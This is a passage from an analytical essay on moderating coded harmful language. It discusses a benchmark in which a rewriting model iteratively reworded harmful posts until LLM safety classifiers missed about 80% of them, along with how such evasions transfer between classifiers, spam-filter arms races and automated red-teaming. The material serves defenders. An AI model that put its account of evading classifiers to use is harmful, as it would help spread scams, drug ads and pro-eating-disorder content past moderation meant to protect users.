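| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
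| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The one-shot figures are already high because the team chose messages that had fooled a real platform. After rewriting, the average success rate more than doubled. It rose fastest in the early rounds and then levelled off, so an evader could get much of the benefit with far fewer than 12 attempts. In 139 of the 229 clusters, the average success rate against these seven models was above 80%.

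Attacks on the classifiers succeeded least often for abuse (62.5%) and most often for pornographic content (91.7%). Jian and colleagues suggest that categories with the most flexible and coded vocabulary are the most vulnerable. The classifiers were leading models at the time, and the published results don't cover their successors.

The test also doesn't measure a classifier's overall quality, because it contains no innocent messages. A classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect result. The prompts, however, discouraged overblocking. The advertising prompt, for example, instructed the model to let a message through if the evidence was weak, to avoid bothering ordinary users. A stricter prompt might have stopped more attacks but produced more false positives. The prompts can't explain the increase from 38.4% to 80.3%, though, since they were the same in both tests.

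### How much depends on the evader's resources

The rewriting model had advantages that a real evader would often lack. It could try out a whole cluster in every round, and the model that revised its instructions read the classifier's reasons for each decision. On a real platform, a user may learn only that a post has disappeared, or may not notice that the platform is showing it to fewer people. Repeated attempts can also get the account banned.

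Some of the success doesn't depend on this feedback. The team took 1,000 final messages developed against one classifier and gave them unchanged to another, testing each combination of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 49% and 55% of the attacks succeeded. That is 14 to 21 percentage points more than the second classifier had missed in the one-shot test, compared with 36 to 41 points more when the rewriting targeted it directly, so roughly two fifths to half of the gain carried over. An evader could practise on a publicly available model and then post to a platform that uses a different one, but would do better with feedback from the platform itself.

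The rewriting model's ability mattered even more. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller open model succeeded 39.9% of the time, barely above the 37.1% that Gemini missed without any rewriting. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12.3% of the time because it refused, added warnings or produced harmless text in about 79% of cases. An evader who relies on a well-guarded chatbot may therefore get messages that work less well than the originals. This protection is limited, since the main experiment used a capable model that refused much less often.

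These comparisons also make the 80% figure less alarming as a description of today's platforms. It shows what a capable and persistent automated evader could achieve against a classifier that doesn't change, but not how many real users would make that effort.

### Would people still understand the messages?

The comparison model saw the original message next to the rewritten one, which made its job easier than that of an ordinary reader who sees only the rewritten message in a feed. To check the scores, two people and a supervisor judged whether 438 rewritten messages that had got past a classifier still conveyed the original harmful meaning.

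People recognised the meaning in 84% of the messages that the comparison model had accepted and in 77% of those it had rejected. The automatic score therefore misses many messages that people can understand, but it also accepts some that they can't. Because of these wrong acceptances, the misses don't support Jian and colleagues' conclusion that their success rate is a conservative lower bound.

The average success rate of 80.3% could be too high or too low. If only 84% of the successful attacks were really understandable, the rate would fall to about 67%. Some of the remaining 19.7% of messages also got past the classifier, and people would recognise the meaning in about 77% of those. If all the remaining messages had got through, the understandable ones would add 15 points, for a total of about 82%. The true rate is therefore probably between 67% and 82%, though this range is approximate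 because the human check pooled messages from all 13 systems in the study, including smaller ones.

Even the lower figure is high, so the comprehension limit did not constrain the rewriting model much. In the Stanford experiment, by contrast, a single code word usually destroyed the meaning. The difference probably lies in the kind of rewording. The Stanford researcher inserted code words with no history, whereas EvoHarmBench started from messages by real people who had already found wordings that worked, and required each revision to keep the meaning recognisable. Evaders don't have to accept a method's average trade-off if they can search for the few wordings that people understand but the classifier fails to detect.

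It would still be useful to repeat the human check with readers from different groups who see only the rewritten message. A gambling advertisement that makes sense to regular gamblers but not to most people may still succeed, unless it has to attract newcomers.

### What the defender wasn't allowed to do

The other six systems were small models with billions of parameters, three in their original form and three that the team had trained further on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. Half of those posts were harmful, and they covered the same five categories as the test. The training hardly helped, lowering the average success rate from 91.3% to 91.0%. The rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model but rose slightly for the other two.

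That is a reason not to rely on a single round of training with ordinary platform data, but it is little evidence for or against continuous updating. The additional training took place before the test, so it couldn't include the wordings that the rewriting model later produced. None of the 13 systems used retrieval, a glossary or live search, and none could learn between rounds, while the evader adapted 12 times.

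An updated knowledge base might do considerably better. The messages in a cluster share one set of rewriting instructions, so one labelled message should often resemble the rest. Rapid Response needed only one example of each jailbreak strategy, although it also retrained the classifier. Retrieval could similarly recognise a family of reworded advertisements after a person labels a few.

It might also do worse than this suggests. Once its messages stopped getting through, the rewriting model could respond by trying wordings that resemble innocent entries or no entries at all. Punctuation inside words already undid most of Class-RAG's gain from new examples. Only a direct test could show which effect would be stronger.

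Such a test would let the defender respond after each round. People would label a realistic fraction of the missed messages, after a realistic delay, and add them to the knowledge base. The evader would then try again. The test would also need innocent messages that use the same words, because a defender could otherwise win by adding entries that block far too much. Comparison with a classifier that never changes would show how much the updates help, and for how many rounds.

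### Instagram's restricted tags

Benchmarks can't show how a large community reacts to a new filter. One of the best-documented cases began in 2012, when Instagram restricted tags used by pro-eating-disorder communities, which present disorders such as anorexia as a reasonable way of living. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises a study of the aftermath in which Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

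Instagram left the posts up but removed some tags from search results, and for others it showed a warning and links to sources of help. People largely stopped using the tags that no longer worked in searches, but replaced them with altered spellings. The 17 restricted terms had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107.

The variants illustrate the comprehension limit. A tag is useful only if other people can find it, and a slightly different spelling kept users connected to the community in a way that a completely new word would not have. Instagram's search also helped, because a search for one term now brought up dozens of similar, unrestricted ones. De Choudhury points out that people had previously found only the tag they were looking for.

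A list of the 17 original tags would have missed all of these variants. A program that compares spellings could have caught many of them with few false positives, since hardly anyone would misspell a distinctive tag in the same way for an innocent reason. Altered spellings also affected the language models in the Stanford experiment less than other kinds of rewording did. The Instagram case is therefore strong evidence against a fixed blocklist but weaker evidence against a knowledge base with good spelling rules.

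Posts with the new tags received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger eating disorder community. This comparison can't establish Georgia Tech's conclusion that the ban made matters worse, though the conclusion may be right. The people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed members, and their posts would probably have attracted more responses under any tag. Instagram restricted the tags for everyone at once, so there was no similar unrestricted group to compare them with.

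Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) later examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that spelling variation became more frequent over time. They point out that distinctive spelling also helps communities build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders, so evasion may not be the only reason. A variant could therefore stay in use after the filter that prompted it is gone, just as "unalive" has spread to places where no filter exists.

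Many of the people who wrote these posts presumably had eating disorders themselves, so it would be wrong to treat them all as evaders. Chancellor suggests leaving the tags searchable and adding links to help organisations, or having the search box suggest terms related to recovery. A platform could also use a knowledge base that links variants to their original tags to decide when to offer help. Someone offered help has less reason to invent another spelling than someone whose search returns nothing.

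Tags are now a smaller part of the problem. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of eating disorder recovery content on TikTok, describes pro-eating-disorder material as more diffuse than it used to be and adapted to each platform. Some of it is openly harmful, and some reinforces the same ideas only indirectly. An indirect post may contain no coded term for the defender to list, so labelled examples of whole posts are more useful than definitions.

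## What the contest implies for upkeep

When a defender adds an entry for a coded term, evaders may stop using the term, and the sooner they do, the less useful the entry is. Updating a knowledge base is therefore a repeated game, in which each side's best move depends on what the other side will do. Spam researchers have modelled this kind of game for more than 20 years, and they have a longer record of both sides' moves than researchers have for coded language.

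### A spammer who counts the cost

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns gains and losses to both spammer and defender. The spammer gains when a message gets through and loses a little for each word changed. The defender gains from correct decisions, loses from wrong ones, and may have to spend resources collecting information about a message. A rational spammer looks for the set of changes that gets past the filter with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting the message through. Such a spammer won't, for example, rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

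The filter in the paper scores a message by adding up a number for each word:

score = sum of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | ordinary mail)]

Words that are more common in ordinary mail have negative scores, so a spammer can lower a message's total by adding a few of them. The team built a second filter that takes an innocent-looking message, identifies the spam messages a spammer could easily have turned into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

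Both filters were tested on 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages, against a simulated spammer who could change up to 20 words in each message.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adding innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter had missed only 94 spam messages before the spammer changed anything. Neither filter wrongly flagged more than two legitimate messages. But the second filter had a large advantage because it was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's method and costs.

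When the team let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns in the word-adding game, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, the filter learned that those words now appeared in spam, and the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, so the spammer went back to them.

The model's penalty for disguising a message fits coded language well, since evaders also lose readers when they reword too much. Other assumptions fit badly. The model assumes that only spammers alter their messages, but ordinary people write "unalive" too. It also gives each change a fixed penalty, whereas the penalty for using a code word is high when few readers know it and falls as the group learns it.

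### The defender moves first

An evader can usually try out wordings on a classifier that is already running. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built this order into their model. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it before responding. The defender should therefore choose the filter w that minimises

C(w, B(w))

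where B(w) is the senders' best response to that filter and C is the defender's resulting cost. Senders weigh the cost of having messages blocked against the cost of changing them.

Suppose one filter catches 90% of last month's drug advertisements by looking for a popular tag, but only 20% once sellers drop the tag. A second filter looks for how sellers describe prices and delivery, and catches 60% before they respond and 50% afterwards. A defender who tests only on last month's messages will choose the first filter, even though the second catches more once sellers respond.

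Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard classifier, a support vector machine, in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It had little advantage on a collection that covered only about three months. On the collection where they varied the amount of training data, the game-based filters' lead shrank as the data grew. Because the later emails were real, these results are better evidence than tests against a simulated spammer. A defender with plenty of fresh examples should still expect a smaller benefit.

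This model also suits coded language better because it doesn't make the two sides' goals exact opposites. A scammer wants money and doesn't care how many errors the classifier makes, so a defender can succeed by making the scam unprofitable. Another advantage is that the model lets ordinary senders reword their messages to avoid a block. In the paper's calculations they rarely did, even when changes carried little penalty, adding about 1.4 words per message compared with 14.6 for spam. On social media, fear of filters has led ordinary users to reword much more.

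The model's weakest assumptions are that senders know the filter completely and always respond in the best possible way. It also covers only a single exchange, while a knowledge base changes every time someone adds an entry.

### How long evaders keep a listed term

The earlier formula for coverage, exp(−D/L), assumed that a term's lifetime doesn't depend on the defender. Suppose instead that evaders use a term at a steady rate, that an entry for it starts working after D days, and that they abandon the term R days after that. If the classifier catches every use once the entry works, then

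share of use caught = R / (D + R)

With D = 7 and R = 3, the entry covers 3 of the term's 10 days, or 30%. Cutting D to 1 raises the share to 3 days out of 4, or 75%.

| Evaders abandon the term after | D = 30 days | D = 7 days | D = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| 3 days | 9% | 30% | 75% |
| 30 days | 50% | 81% | 97% |
| 365 days | 92% | 98% | 99.7% |

Moving from D = 7 to D = 1 helps most when evaders take a few days to react. If they take a year, a defender with D = 7 already catches nearly everything, and if they take two hours, even a defender with D = 1 catches little.

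Some evaders do react that fast. Slides from Virus Bulletin (2006), a computer security conference, show how spammers responded when defenders began blocking web addresses in advance. One domain was registered at 1:28 in the morning and appeared in spam two minutes later. Spammers can easily replace a web address because nobody has to learn it before clicking on it, whereas a new code word is useless until readers know what it means.

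Faster updates can also shorten R. Evaders whose posts disappear within a day will notice sooner and may start preparing replacements in advance. If R falls in proportion to D, from 3 days to about 10 hours, the defender who updates seven times as fast still catches 30%.

Even then, the faster updates make life harder for the evaders. They need a new term every 1.4 days instead of every 10, or about 255 a year instead of 37. Suppose that readers need half a day to learn each one. The share of the time in which messages are both understood and uncaught is then

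(D − 0.5) / (D + R)

which falls from 65% to 35%. The defender has nearly halved the evaders' useful time without catching a larger share of their messages.

Quick listing helps less against a closed group, which could agree on its next 50 terms in one private chat. It may also push evaders towards words that are harder to list. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users replace banned spellings with new ones or take over innocent tags such as "#edsheeran", which a platform can't block without disrupting ordinary posts by the singer's fans.

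### What spammers dropped and what they kept

The best long record of evaders responding to a filter comes from SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter whose rules each check a message for one feature. In 2006, Pu and Webb used 495 of these rules to track how spam changed. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, Pu and Webb found that 48% of the features died out, 13% persisted and 39% fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

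Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam emails and got 51%, 31% and 18%. They had to invent their own definitions. These also count a feature that rarely appeared as extinct, so the agreement on "about half" may be partly coincidence.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) tested whether filters caused the changes by running six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The table shows how common some features were before and after SpamAssassin introduced a rule for them.

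| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forged Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer with a home-type internet address | 1% | 7% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

How hard each feature is to give up explains much of this pattern. Spammers could fix a forged number or stop using capitals without weakening the offer. A drug seller wants buyers to see the name of the drug, and a spammer who sends mail through hijacked home computers can't easily replace them. The illegal characters don't fit this explanation, since they should have been easy to drop. But one rule seldom blocks a message alone, so spammers can keep a feature that the filter detects as long as the message's total score stays below five points.

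The timing is also a reason for caution, because tricks with HTML, the code that formats an email, began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin released its rules against them in 2004. Other filters may have caught them earlier, or spammers may have moved on for other reasons.

Nick Feamster of Georgia Tech argued in 2006 that content-based filters were "fighting a losing battle", because spammers can change their text more easily than defenders can build filters. He proposed using network properties instead. For coded language, the equivalent would be for each entry to record the term and what tends to accompany it, such as certain payment details or groups of accounts that post together, since these take more effort to replace than a word.

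Neither side won this contest. Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* and concluded that spam was changing rather than dying out. Coded language may change differently, because many of the features in these studies are technical details that no reader sees, while a group can be attached to its vocabulary and keep using a word that a filter already catches.

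### How often to update

Updating once a year or less was too slow for spam. SpamAssassin's developers built its January 2007 ruleset from spam they had already seen. It was the best of the six rulesets for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of romance games, proposes updating a list of slang every week. Software extracts new words that have become frequent in fan forums, a language model assesses how people use them, and a person reviews the candidates. The list would start with about 320 Chinese and 85 English terms that standard lists lack. On the Chinese network Weibo, toxic posts with disguised wording drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for openly toxic ones. The disguise may not have caused the difference, but a filter that catches only open abuse misses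 the toxic posts that draw more comments on average.

A weekly batch adds three and a half days to the lag on average, since a term can turn up at any point in the week. That matters far more for a drug seller's code that lasts ten days than for slang that lasts months. A sensible compromise is to update weekly by default and add an entry the same day if the harm is severe or use is rising quickly. Updating everything daily would take more of reviewers' time and produce more mistakes, mostly for terms that will still be in use the next week.

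### Whether to publish the list

With a public list, outsiders can find mistakes and ordinary users can see which words they don't need to avoid. But evaders can also see when to switch, which shortens R.

One case suggests that this danger can be small. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a blog post by one of the filter's developers, describes a rule that matched 17% of the project's spam collection and none of its legitimate mail. The rule appeared in the public code in May 2004 and in a release that September. A year after its publication, it still matched a good portion of spam. The developer suspected that many spammers used pirated software they couldn't update, and that AOL's filters were a more tempting target.

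He chose this rule to show that some rules last, so it isn't typical. It also detected a marker that spam software put inside each message, which a spammer couldn't change without new software. Anyone can type a different code word, so publishing a list of code words is riskier.

Secrecy also has limits. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to Dalvi's assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, but they also showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some hidden filters to get past them. An evader with a few spare accounts can find out whether a platform blocks a particular term. Keeping the list of blocked terms secret delays evaders, but less so when the terms are already well known.

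The defender can publish the policy, its error rates and the number of entries it has withdrawn, and show the full list only to outside auditors and specialist groups. It can also publish entries for words such as "unalive", whose meaning is widely known, and release the rest once evaders have abandoned the terms. New entries for scams and drug sales should stay private as long as they still help catch people.

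### Whether to reveal a block at once

Evaders also learn from what happens to their own messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) studies a system that replaces blocked text with symbols, often masking only part of a message. The researchers followed users whose messages had been masked to see how they reworded them. A partial mask protects readers immediately and leaves the rest of the conversation intact, but it also shows the sender which word to change.

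Suppose an entry starts working after one day and evaders usually abandon the term three days later. If the platform hides their messages without telling them right away, and they keep using the term for seven days instead of three, the share of those messages caught rises from 75% to 88%. But an honest user whose innocent message is hidden without notice can't appeal, and may talk to nobody for a week without knowing it. Delaying notice would also confirm the suspicion that platforms secretly suppress posts.

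A better default is to tell people promptly that the platform has blocked their message and which policy it applied, without marking the word that triggered the block. Withholding the word should help somewhat. When Jian and colleagues tested rewritten messages on a classifier that the rewriting hadn't targeted, about half or more of the gain from rewriting disappeared. Delayed notice is easier to justify for accounts that reviewers have already linked to a scam, and a platform can then close a group of them at once.

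### The life of an entry

An entry shouldn't go straight from a reviewer's notes to automatic removals. The table sets out one possible life cycle.

| Stage | Effect on messages | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | None | Reviewers confirm the coded meaning |
| Trial | Matching messages go to reviewers | The entry passes tests on innocent text |
| Active | The classifier uses it in automatic decisions | Harmful use stops, or the meaning changes |
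| Dormant | None, but software counts matches | Harmful use returns |
| Withdrawn | None; the record explains the mistake | Usually nothing |

How accurate an active entry must be depends on how bad its mistakes are. In their tests, Dalvi and colleagues gave a correct decision a value of 1 and a missed spam message a value of −1. If a wrongly flagged message has a value of −10, flagging is worthwhile only when the odds that the message is harmful exceed

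(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

which means a probability of about 85%. If a wrong flag counts as −100, the required probability is 98%. An entry on trial can be less accurate, because a wrong match costs only a reviewer's time.

The test needs innocent messages that contain the term, often in large numbers. If the classifier flags none out of n such messages, the defender can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong flags is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 messages with no wrong flags to establish a rate below 1%, and about 6,000 to establish one below 0.05%, the rate that gave the common word in the earlier example a precision of 89%. Words with common innocent uses need the most examples, but they also have the most available. A smaller test is enough for a word like "gorillion", which hardly anyone uses innocently.

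The defender should also rerun a sample of messages that don't contain the term. If the classifier retrieves examples by similarity, a new example can change its decisions about messages with quite different words.

Testing takes time, which evaders can use. With R = 3, one extra day before an entry takes effect lowers the share caught from 75% to 60%. Trials reduce this loss because reviewers can remove the harmful messages they see during the trial.

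After release, reviewers should read a random sample of the messages the entry flags. If 45 out of 50 flags are right, the true precision is probably between 79% and 96%. A sample of 50 is too small to tell a good entry from a very good one, but large enough to identify a disastrous one quickly. Software can also suspend an entry that flags far more messages than expected from its trial.

The system should log which entries the classifier received with each message, so that the defender can trace the decisions a bad entry affected. When a reviewer withdraws an entry, software can reclassify the messages that were classified with it, restore the innocent ones and cancel any penalties. The defender should also remove the mislabelled messages from the training data before next retraining the classifier. Outsiders can corrupt updates through the cases they submit, so no entry should become active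 on the evidence of a single source, or of many reports that arrive together from new accounts.

### When to retire an entry

SpamAssassin's developers retired rules quickly. Calais Guerra and colleagues examined several releases and found that each dropped 26% to 53% of the rules in the previous one they examined. This kept the filter manageable, but some old tactics were still in use. In 2010, the newest ruleset was the best match for only about 60% of spam, and older rulesets did better on the rest. The share best matched by the 2007 ruleset had started to rise again, which the team thought might mean that spammers were returning to a tactic the newer rules detected poorly. The team suggested combining old and new filters.

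The cycling words in Dalvi's repeated game are another reason to make old entries dormant instead of deleting them. If a defender deletes an entry because evaders have dropped the term, evaders can safely use it again. Keeping dormant entries takes little extra work, because software can count matches for thousands of them while the classifier's prompt and search index hold only the active ones. A defender might make an entry dormant after three months without a confirmed harmful use, and reactivate it after a few new ones. Three months is a guess, and each defender should adjust it to how often its own terms return.

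Each active entry also needs a review date, so that maintainers can check whether the word's meaning has changed. The dormancy rule would never make the entry for "goyslop" dormant, because people still use the word constantly. Reviews should come sooner for words whose use is growing outside the group that coined them.

### Whether to predict new variants

If a defender could list a term before evaders used it, D would be zero. An early attempt at something similar gave poor results. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs could find kinds of attack that a classifier's developers hadn't seen. They took toxic comments of five kinds, such as threats and insults, and hid one kind at a time. Each program received 25 comments of the other kinds and had to produce new comments that belonged to the hidden kind and fooled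 Perspective API.

Replacing words with synonyms succeeded at most 2% of the time. The best language-model methods succeeded only about 5% of the time, because they mostly produced new versions of the kinds they had been given. The 5% figure is uncertain because PaLM 2, the language model behind one of these methods, also judged which kind each comment belonged to, and it was wrong 14% to 24% of the time when checked against human labels.

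Automated searches for weaknesses have since improved. *Active Attacks* (2025) retrains the target model after each round, so the attacking program has to look for new weaknesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding more numerous and varied failures than manual testing and several earlier automated methods. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says automated attacks revealed new problems before release and greatly shortened the time needed to fix them.

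These programs look for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, and software can immediately check whether a prompt has worked. But a new code word works only if a community adopts it, which no program can test in advance. A model could easily produce a thousand innocent words that might one day mean "heroin", but listing them all would produce far more false positives than additional correct detections.

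Altered forms are more predictable. Firoozfar and colleagues note that many new codes combine known mechanisms, although people also invent new mechanisms. The otome study proposes converting Chinese text to Pinyin, its spelling in Latin letters, to check whether it sounds like a known vulgar term, and converting lookalike characters to a standard form. These steps can catch a spelling that nobody has used before. But many innocent phrases also sound like vulgar terms, so the defender should first count how often each predicted form appears in old, harmless posts.

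The gain would be modest. On Weibo, substitutions of sound or appearance made up 5% of the toxic passages in that study, while community slang and memes made up 26%. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages used some kind of disguise, so these predictable substitutions were about an eighth of the disguised passages. If a defender with D = 7 and R = 3 caught all of these substitutions from the first day, it would catch 39% of disguised use instead of 30%. Evaders would then have a reason to switch from altered spellings to slang, which would shrink the gain.
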